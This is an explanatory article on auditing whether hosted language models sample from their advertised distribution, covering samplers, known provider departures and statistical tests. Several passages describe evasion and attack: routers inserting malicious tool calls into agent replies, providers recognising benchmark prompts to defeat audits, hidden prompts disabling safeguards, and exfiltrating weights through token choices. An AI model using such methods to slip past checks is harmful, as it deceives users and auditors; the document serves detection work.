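# How to check that a hosted language model samples honestly from its stated distribution

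## What does it mean for a hosted model to sample honestly?

A hosted language model is a text-generating neural network that runs on a provider's computers. A user sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider sends back a reply. Many users can't run the model themselves, because the provider keeps the model's parameters (weights) secret or because the model is too large for their machines.

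For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. A token is a word or piece of a word. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The user usually receives only the picked tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving model outputs cryptographically, lists four things such a user cannot tell: which model produced the text, whether the provider quantized it more heavily than advertised, whether the answer stopped early, and whether the random choices used the promised randomness. Quantizing a model means storing or computing it in fewer bits, which saves the provider money and slightly changes the model's probabilities.

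Providers can save money by departing from what they advertise. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which presents a proof system for closed models, lists smaller models, coarser quantization, skipped layers, shortened context and cached answers as ways to do this. The provider may also be a victim. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls the server and smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of tokens. A verifier is anyone who checks a reply for such departures, whether the user, an outside auditor or the provider's own monitoring team.

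### From logits to probabilities

One run of the model's computation, from the tokens so far to a set of scores, is a forward pass. The scores are logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v and T is a positive number, the temperature, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing, because the constant cancels.

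Suppose a prompt ends "The sky today is" and the vocabulary has four tokens: *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *pink*. Let their logits be 2.303, 1.792, 1.099 and 0, which are the natural logarithms of 10, 6, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 the exponentials add to 20, so the probabilities are 10/20, 6/20, 3/20 and 1/20.

| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Cumulative sum | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
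|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *blue* | 2.303 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.379 |
| *grey* | 1.792 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.247 | 0.294 |
| *clear* | 1.099 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.062 | 0.208 |
| *pink* | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.120 |

A low temperature T concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across tokens. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it involves no randomness.

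Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In a real vocabulary, the implausible tokens together might hold 3% of the probability (Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure), and a reply of 500 tokens would then almost certainly contain at least one of them. Samplers therefore often filter out unlikely tokens. Top-k filtering keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p filtering, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. With k = 2, *blue* and *grey* remain at 0.625 and 0.375. With p = 0.9, *blue*, *grey* and *clear* remain at about 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158.

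The order of these steps changes the result. Aboulalaâ gives the convention as temperature, top-k, top-p, renormalisation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for checking replies by recomputing them, puts the filters first and applies the temperature only at the draw. With T = 0.5 and p = 0.9, applying the temperature first gives *blue* and *grey* a combined probability of 0.93, so the top-p filter removes *clear*. If the filter comes first, it keeps *clear*, which ends up with a probability of about 0.06. Two providers could therefore advertise identical settings but sample from different distributions.

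OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, lists other controls that act on the same numbers: a bias that clients can add to the logit of any chosen token, penalties for repeated tokens, and a mode that forces the reply to fit a given data format. The stated distribution is the set of token probabilities that follow from the advertised weights, prompt, number format and sampling settings, so it has to account for all of these controls.

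### The draw

Inverse-CDF sampling, also called the inverse probability transform, is the easier of the two common ways to draw a token. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, and the cumulative sums in the table mark where each token's interval ends. It then draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the first token whose cumulative sum exceeds u. If u = 0.62, it falls between 0.50 and 0.80, so the sampler returns the second token, *grey*. The method is exact because u lands in each interval with probability equal to the interval's length, which is 0.30 for *grey*.

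The Gumbel-max method generates a uniform random value u(v) for each token v, converts it to a noise term g(v) = −ln(−ln u(v)), which has a Gumbel distribution, and adds that to z(v)/T. The sampler picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the uniform values for *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *pink* are 0.40, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.60. The noise terms are then 0.087, 1.246, −0.186 and 0.672, and the totals at temperature 1 are 2.390, 3.038, 0.913 and 0.672. The sampler again picks *grey*, this time because its larger noise term raised its total above that of *blue*.

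Aboulalaâ gives a short proof that this produces the right probabilities. Let s(v) be z(v)/T, and let S be the sum of exp(s(w)) over all tokens w. The probability that v has the highest total is the integral, over all x, of the density of v's total at x times the probability that every other total is below x. For Gumbel noise, that product is exp(s(v)) · exp(−x) · exp(−S · exp(−x)). Substituting y = exp(−x) turns the integral into exp(s(v)) times the integral of exp(−Sy) from 0 to infinity, which equals exp(s(v))/S, the softmax probability of v.

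Rinberg and colleagues give Ollama and Hugging Face as examples of software that uses inverse-CDF sampling, and vLLM, a widely used serving engine, as one that uses Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max is fast because a graphics processor can perturb all the logits in parallel without sorting or summing them. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) merges the draw into the matrix multiplication that produces the logits. The program works through the vocabulary in blocks, keeps the highest perturbed score from each, and never writes the full list of logits to the processor's main memory. This cut the time per output token by up to 10% in the paper's tests. A provider that samples this way has no complete list of probabilities after the draw, and would have to compute one separately to show it to anyone.

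Both samplers get their random values from a pseudorandom generator, so neither needs true randomness. The generator is a program that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of values. In Rinberg and colleagues' version, the sampler hashes the seed with the token's position and derives that position's random values from the result. Each sampler always returns the same token for the same logits and seed. In practice, the logits themselves can differ slightly between honest runs because of small rounding differences, called numerical noise.

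The tokens match only if the sampler and its settings are the same. Inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling draw from identical probabilities, but they use the random stream differently, so the same seed will often produce different tokens. Top-k filtering can also change the token. With k = 2, the boundary between *blue* and *grey* moves from 0.50 to 0.625, so u = 0.62 selects *blue* instead of *grey*.

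Serving engines add further steps, such as speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects each one. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes how vLLM does this. If the large model gives the proposed token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the engine accepts the token when u · q is less than p, with u derived from the request's seed and the token's position. After a rejection, it uses Gumbel-max to draw from the part of the large model's distribution that exceeds the draft model's. The output still follows the large model's probabilities, but a token can now depend on several random values and on the draft model, so anyone reproducing it needs to know about both.

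### Three claims

Solberg expresses an honest reply as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output that the function F returns for the weights W, the prompt x and a seed r that the server did not choose. A provider that promises this makes three claims, and each can be false while the other two are true.

The probability claim is that the distribution came from the advertised model and settings. A cheaper substitute might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The cuts would then fall at 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, and u = 0.62 would still select *grey*. The substitute would therefore give the user the same token as the model they paid for.

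The randomness claim is that nobody chose the random values to suit the provider. Even with the right model and the right cuts, a provider that wants *grey* can set u to 0.62 or try seeds until one gives *grey* (seed grinding). Users may not notice any loss of quality, but a party that can pick any of the four tokens can send two bits of hidden information with each one. Rinberg and colleagues want to narrow this channel.

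The delivery claim is that the user receives the drawn text, complete and unaltered. A provider could run the right model with fair randomness and then edit a sentence, stop halfway to save computation, or discard the reply and draw another. Even a single redraw can have a large effect. If a provider redraws whenever the first draw is not *grey*, the chance of *grey* rises from 0.30 to 0.51. Early stopping needs a separate check. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the statement to be proved because otherwise any opening fragment of a valid reply would also pass.

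Altering a reply breaks the delivery claim only if the provider's published rules don't allow the change. OpenAI's documented interface, for example, lets clients cap the length of a reply, name sequences at which generation stops (which the returned text then omits), and request moderation that can block the output.

### What a single reply can show

In the example, an honest sampler can return any of the four tokens. It returns *pink* once in twenty draws on average, so a user who receives *pink* cannot conclude that the provider cheated. Receiving *blue* does not show that the draw was fair, since a provider that always returns *blue* would have sent it too.

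Any particular reply of ordinary length is extremely unlikely in advance, whether or not the provider is honest, so a long reply's low probability alone does not show that the provider sampled dishonestly. For example, if the most likely token had probability 0.50 at every step, even the most likely 20-token reply would have a probability of about one in a million.

A single reply can still count against a provider if the stated distribution rules something out. Under top-p filtering at 0.9, *pink* has probability zero, so one appearance of it contradicts the stated settings, unless *pink* is close enough to the threshold for numerical noise to have let it in. Greedy decoding allows only one token at each position, apart from near-ties, so a verifier who can compute the logits can check every token. Knowing the seed similarly narrows a random draw to one token. If the verifier knows that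 u was 0.62, the token must be *grey*, but the verifier still has to trust that the provider didn't choose 0.62 to get *grey*.

Without the seed, a verifier needs many draws to check randomness, and can still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a verifier might send the sky prompt ten times and accuse the provider if *grey* comes back at least six times. The verifier would then wrongly accuse an honest provider about 4.7% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The verifier would always catch the provider that always sends *grey*, but would catch the one that redraws once, and so returns *grey* with probability 0.51, only about 40% of the time.

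Raising the threshold would lower both percentages, so a fair comparison between tests requires more than one threshold. The usual summary is the AUC, a score for how well a test separates honest from dishonest runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A test with a high AUC can still detect few dishonest runs at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report AUC at a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a wrongful accusation may be harmful.

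### What "stated" means for open and closed models

All of this assumes that there is a stated distribution to compare with. There can be one for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Karvonen and colleagues call the full list of what the provider must fix a "specification". It covers the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and filters, and the seed. Their reference setup used 16-bit precision, a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 50. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and such a specification can compute the probabilities at every position of a reply, to within numerical noise.

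To compute the distribution a hosted model should sample from, a verifier needs the sampling settings as well as the weights. Moonshot AI publishes these settings for its own service, and they differ among its Kimi models. The default temperature is 0.6 for the kimi-k2 series and 1.0 for the kimi-k2-thinking series, while kimi-k2.6 has top-p fixed at 0.95 and a temperature that users cannot change. A verifier who assumed one default for all of them would compute the wrong distribution and might accuse an honest service of sampling dishonestly.

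Solberg's *Sable* shows how precise a provider's statement can be. It replaces the floating-point model with one that works entirely in integers, and its sampling rule leaves no room for rounding differences. The most probable token gets a weight of 4,096, and every other token gets a proportional weight, rounded to a whole number. For the sky example at temperature 1, the weights are 4,096, 2,458, 1,229 and 410, which total 8,193. A random value 62% of the way along gives 5,079, which falls in the range for *grey*. However, tokens with less than about 1/8,192 of the leading token's probability round to zero and can never appear. Users can also hold the provider only to the integer model's distribution, which differs somewhat from the original model's.

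The provider of a closed-weight model, who alone holds its parameters, usually publishes a description of some sampling controls but not the distribution itself. OpenAI documents a top-p setting and a temperature between 0 and 2, with higher values making the output "more random". It marks the seed parameter as deprecated and does not guarantee that repeated requests will give the same result. Its API can return log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer posted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Any log probabilities that are available come from the same provider whose sampling is being checked.

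Some closed models also don't allow changes to the sampler. Another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, records an error from gpt-5-nano, which accepted only the default temperature of 1. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. With an error, the user at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that these parameters "will be ignored" for that model. A user who requests temperature 0.2 without reading the guide could believe that the setting had been applied. Fixed settings also rule out greedy decoding, the only mode in which a draw involves no chance.

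The client also doesn't know the full context from which the model computes its logits. Providers often add their own instructions before the user's text, and many models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. As Song observes, the client of a closed model never has the weights, the full context or the seed, so it cannot run checks that require all three.

A closed provider could still state something by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it and that the provider can open later. Song proposes one that covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. "Honest" would then mean consistent with the committed configuration, and a provider could not switch to a coarser quantization and still prove that its replies matched. But the commitment does not establish that the configuration is the model the provider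 advertises. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the downloaded weights and compare, as Solberg notes. With closed weights, nobody outside the company can do that, so a provider that committed to a cheaper model from the start would pass every consistency check.

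## How do hosted models depart from their stated distribution in practice?

The best-documented departure was an accident at the model's own developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude models to three bugs, one of which removed the most likely token from sampling.

### Dropped tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic filters tokens with top-p, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, so its sampler must first find the most probable tokens. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, it did this with a fast, approximate version of top-k. The approximation was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If the sampler dropped *blue* in the sky example, *grey*, *clear* and *pink* would have probabilities of 0.60,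 0.30 and 0.10.

Anthropic had found a related fault in December 2024, when its TPU code sometimes dropped the top token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate top-k. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on September 4, about ten days after deploying it. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug.

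The other two bugs overlapped with this one. From August 25 to September 2, a misconfiguration gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic describes this as a separate fault, though Karvonen and colleagues attribute the symptoms to the dropped tokens. A routing error also sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests starting on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

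Anthropic needed weeks to find these faults, even though it had the weights, the logits and the source code. Its benchmarks missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With the top-k bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company has since switched to exact top-k and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

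### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so many companies host them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the resulting tool calls with those from the official service. Tool calls are the structured messages a model uses to have outside software do something, such as run a search.

The first score, trigger similarity, measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made and the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The second score, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's calls that fit the required data format. Because sampling is random, even repeated runs of the official service don't fully match each other. Their average trigger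 similarity was 76% for kimi-k2-thinking and 84% for the K2 0905 model, and Moonshot set the pass marks at 73% and 80%.

The latest tables on the project's page date from November 15, 2025. On kimi-k2-thinking, nine of eleven commercial hosts passed. NovitaAI narrowly failed with 72.22%, and Chutes failed with 68.10%, making 3,657 tool calls compared with the official service's 1,958. On K2 0905, ten of twelve hosts passed, and Groq (69.52%) and Nebius (50.60%) failed.

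The hosts rank differently on schema accuracy. All of Groq's K2 0905 calls fitted the format, but 28% of Together's did not, even though Together had passed the trigger test. Moonshot advises hosts to force the format during generation, so a perfect schema score may reflect that constraint and is weak evidence that the underlying probabilities are right.

A poor score doesn't prove cheating either. The open-source serving engines vLLM and SGLang had schema accuracies of only 76% and 73% on K2 0905. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer who tried in good faith to match the official service calls his first results "shockingly different". In April 2026, Kimi introduced a successor tool alongside its K2.6 model. The announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Kimi responded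 by fixing the temperature and top-p in thinking mode on its own service. It then found what it calls "widespread" further differences between the official service and other hosts. The new tool first checks that a host enforces the sampling settings, then runs longer benchmarks, including a mathematics test meant to expose quantization damage that short tests miss. Kimi promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gave scores only for Kimi's own service.

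### Substituted models

A host can also run a different model from the one it claims to serve. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) put questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a poet", to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter. Each endpoint is one host's version of one model. He compared the answers with those of 94 known models, and 92 of the endpoints matched the model their host claimed to serve.

One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 31B instead. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When Parikh asked the model its name, it answered "Gemma 4" two times out of three. Three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are exactly Gemma's counts, whereas Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that left the choice of host to OpenRouter came back with Gemma's token counts. The host replied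 that it served Meta's official 8-bit release and did not address the token counts. By October 20, 2026, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

The remaining three mismatches are less clear. A Kimi K2.5 endpoint behaved like the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not determine the cause of the mismatch for a DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint or for Mistral Small 3.2 on Mistral's own service.

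Mismatches are more common among resellers, which pass requests to a model they don't run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", resellers with undocumented supply routes, whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with a classifier that recognises models by their answers, and it identified 11 as a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

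Cost-cutting does not explain some of those 11 results. The classifier identified a model sold as GPT-4o-mini at one reseller as GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini at another as GPT-5, both larger and more expensive than the models claimed. In a controlled test, the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so chance errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches in 24, though that test covered only three claimed models. The largest loss of quality is also the hardest to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the classifier identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three.

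*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., November 2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. It found differences in answer accuracy at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and at two of the other ten, though the gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a reseller's "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the official model. Six resellers differed from the official service both in the first test and in a repeat 11 to 18 days later. Another reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official model in the first test, but in the repeat it sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. A user would see this pattern if some requests went to an older model.

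A reseller can appear to match the official service while sending some requests to a different model. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a reseller that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna escaped detection 96% of the time.

### Hidden prompts and undisclosed quantization

Even the right model gives different probabilities if somebody adds text before the user's prompt. Five of the resellers that Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Either a hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain this. At one reseller, account balances showed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

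*AgentProv* (2026) compared the token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models with the counts expected from the official format, and identified nine endpoints as having hidden prompts. Five exceeded the expected count by a single token, which is too little to hold an instruction, and the largest surplus was 25 tokens. Developers' closed models can have far more added text. Parikh's one-line question was counted as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7, though he could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added the text.

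Undisclosed quantization is harder to attribute to a specific host. Many hosts declare their number format, and *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, penalises only those that diverge without notice. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, put ten OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models in a separate group because they served roughly 4-bit weights, documented adding a system prompt, or ignored the requested temperature. *API-TAIL* also found that one model's developer applied a penalty on repeated tokens at its own endpoint. These are departures from the distribution a user would compute from the weights, but some were disclosed.

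Parikh also cites an earlier test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in which 11 of 31 Llama endpoints had different output distributions from Meta's weights. Quantization, a hidden prompt or an altered setting could account for some of those differences. The output text itself gives little sign of quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

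### Which claims the known cases break

Almost all of these cases break the probability claim.

| Departure | Evidence | Claim broken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three bugs | Confirmed by the provider | Probability |
| Kimi K2 hosts that differ from the official service | Measured; causes vary | Probability |
| Gemma 4 sold as Llama 4 Maverick | Answers and token counts agree; the host disputes it | Probability |
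| Resellers whose answers differ from the official model's | Measured; cause unknown | Probability, most likely |
| Text added before the prompt | Inferred from token counts | Probability |
| Tool calls returned although the client had disabled them | Observed at 4 of 20 resellers; cause unknown | Probability or delivery |
| Malicious tool calls inserted into replies | Observed at 9 of 428 routers | Delivery |
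| Seed grinding | No case in these studies | Randomness |

The clearest breach of the delivery claim comes from routers, which forward requests from coding agents to models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious tool calls, which an agent might run on the developer's own machine. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injections in 3,332 replies, but their requests contained no passwords or long agent sessions that might trigger an attack, and they never executed a returned command. They received 30 tool calls that their requests had ruled out, 24 of them from one reseller, but none when they repeated the test.

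The lack of reported cases of providers manipulating randomness is weak evidence that they sample fairly. These audits compare answers, tool calls and token counts, and none inspects the random values used in sampling. A provider that ran the right model but occasionally chose its seeds instead of generating them randomly would have passed nearly all of these audits.

### Motives

Saving compute is the obvious motive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a reseller that charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one keeps the difference, and that the risk of detection has historically been low. The reseller can save money by replacing only some replies. If the substitute costs a fifth as much, sending it a tenth of the requests cuts the bill by 8%. Cai and colleagues add that a busy provider might reroute requests to a variant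 with spare capacity, without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The audits seldom establish the motive. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, say that the mismatches they found do not show what the operators intended.

A second motive is to steer content, as the malicious routers did. Hidden prompts could also steer content, but token counts reveal only their length. Miao and colleagues also warn of secretly fine-tuned models and of prompts that disable a model's safeguards, but they did not observe either.

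Favouring a sponsor is only a possibility so far. A provider could do it by raising the logit of a brand name, trying seeds until the brand appears, or editing it into the finished reply, and each method would break a different claim. None of these audits tested for it, and Wu and colleagues' search for out-of-place packages and web addresses in code would have caught only crude versions.

A provider might also watermark its text to recognise it later. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists watermarking among the changes that hosts of open-weight models may make, but gives no count of hosts that do. Some watermarks control the random values used in the draw, so they are relevant to the randomness claim.

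Finally, a provider may want to look better to evaluators than to its customers. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions, answers them with the genuine model and sends all other requests to a cheaper model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a lookup table is enough to defeat any audit that draws only on a public list of questions. This too is a threat model, although Liu and colleagues found two routers that adapted their behaviour to evade detection. Moonshot has published half of its test requests and Parikh has published all 96 of his questions, so a provider could recognise them.

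## What can a user learn from the replies alone?

Many replies together can show that a provider's output differs from what the advertised model would produce. To audit the provider with a hypothesis test, the verifier assumes that the provider is honest (the null hypothesis), works out how the replies should then be distributed, and accuses the provider only if the actual replies would be improbable under that distribution. For an open-weight model, the verifier can get the expected distribution from a trusted copy of the weights. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know about the audit.

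### How many draws a small difference takes

In the sky example, *pink* has a probability of 5%. Suppose a provider's altered model returns it 6% of the time, and a verifier sends the prompt n times and counts. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% and catch the altered model 80% of the time (its detection rate, or power), the verifier needs approximately

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

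draws, where p₀ is the honest probability and p₁ the altered one. The constants are the distances, in standard deviations, that cut off 5% and 20% of a normal curve. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.06, n is about 3,100. An honest provider would return *pink* about 155 times in that many draws, give or take 12, and the altered model about 186 times. The verifier accuses the provider if the count exceeds roughly 175.

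If the altered model returns *pink* 5.5% of the time instead of 6%, n rises to about 12,100. Halving the gap from the honest probability quadruples the number of draws needed, because the random error in a measured frequency shrinks only with the square root of that number. These figures assume that the verifier knows the honest probability exactly. A verifier who must estimate it by sampling would need about 6,400 draws from each model to tell 5% from 6%.

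A test that combines evidence from many tokens needs far fewer requests than one that checks a single token at a time, because quantization or a different model shifts thousands of probabilities at once and each reply contains many tokens. The main design choice is how to reduce a whole reply to something countable.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the provider and the reference copy, then estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of replies. The calculation uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies are. It adds the average similarity between pairs of provider replies to the average similarity between pairs of reference replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a provider reply and a reference reply. If both sets come from the same distribution,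 the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero.

The simplest kernel scores 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others. *AgentProv* points out that, with this kernel, the MMD is the squared distance between two frequency tables. In the sky example, the cheaper substitute gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 instead of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Two honest draws match with probability 0.365, two draws from the substitute with probability 0.315, and one draw from each with probability 0.3325. The MMD is therefore 0.365 + 0.315 − 2 × 0.3325 = 0.015, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the four pairs of probabilities.

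Exact matching is useless for long replies, since two 50-token replies are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two replies have the same token (a Hamming kernel). This works with small samples, but it compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, if one model writes "blue sea" or "grey fog" with equal probability, and another writes "blue fog" or "grey sea" with equal probability, the measured discrepancy between them is zero.

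To judge whether a discrepancy is suspiciously large, the verifier repeatedly draws two sets of samples from the reference copy and computes the discrepancy between them. The p-value is the share of these reference discrepancies that are at least as large as the provider's. A verifier who cannot draw the extra samples can instead pool the samples already collected from the provider and the reference copy and repeatedly reshuffle them into two sets, though this may reduce the test's statistical power.

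In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages as prompts and had five Llama and Mistral models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. With ten replies per prompt (250 in total) and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 samples more than half the time after one pass through the data.

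Many APIs return text without marking where the tokens begin and end, so a live audit has the harder task of comparing characters. Even so, the test detected every swap among 13 models except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

The summer 2024 audit that flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints used this character version with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights in at least five of ten repeats. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. An audit with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint, and all three sets cost less than $0.02 at the cheapest.

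### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a provider could watch for it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the provider only once and generate 100 replies to it on the reference copy.

The verifier reduces each reply to a single score, the log-rank. At every position, the reference model ranks its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and less probable tokens raise the score. The verifier then ranks the provider's reply by score among the 100 reference replies, breaking ties at random, and converts that rank to a number between 0 and 1.

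If the provider is honest, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution as the other 100, so it is equally likely to take any place among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompts and however the scores are distributed. The ranks pile up near 1 if the provider's model chooses unlikely tokens too often, and shift towards 0 if its temperature is too low.

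The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the ranks are. For n ranks, it is the sum of the squared differences between the i-th smallest rank and the evenly spaced value (2i − 1)/(2n), plus 1/(12n). For four prompts with ranks 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the statistic is 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 look lopsided, but their statistic is 0.38, still below the usual 5% cutoff of about 0.46. A test with 100 prompts can detect much smaller departures from evenness.

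Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with MMD, giving each test 100 API replies of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5. They simulated a provider that sent between 0 and 100% of requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over that range. Against 4-bit versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the rank test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, and MMD averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. The rank test detected hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards more often, with averages of 86% to 90%. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. For Gemma and Mistral, the averages were between 4% and 9%, close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

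The API bill is small, but the verifier has to generate 10,000 reference replies for 100 prompts. The score also discards information. Two different distributions can produce the same log-ranks, so evenly spread ranks don't prove that the models are identical.

### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests compare the provider with a reference copy run in one particular way, so they can reject an honest provider that runs the model differently. When Zhu and colleagues moved the genuine Llama model to a different type of graphics processor, the rank test rejected it 9.4% of the time and MMD 14.2%, against a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Formatting had a larger effect. One Mistral host left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position, and MMD flagged it every time. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

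*API-TAIL* (October 2026) accounts for these variations by testing against a pool of legitimate configurations. Its central idea is that a different temperature or a default system prompt makes all the replies a little more or less surprising, while partial substitution puts a few very surprising replies among ordinary ones. The test removes the shift that all replies share and then counts the outliers.

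The verifier runs the provider's reply through the reference model to get the probability of each token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. For *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *pink*, the surprisals are 0.69, 1.20, 1.90 and 3.00. Their probability-weighted average, the entropy, is 1.14, and their standard deviation is 0.60. A reply's score is its total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the total's standard deviation. Suppose every position in a 20-token reply had the sky probabilities, and the reply contained eight *blue*, four *grey*, two *clear* and six *pink*, where only one *pink* would be expected. Its total surprisal would be 32.1 against an expected 22.8, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so its score would be about 3.5.

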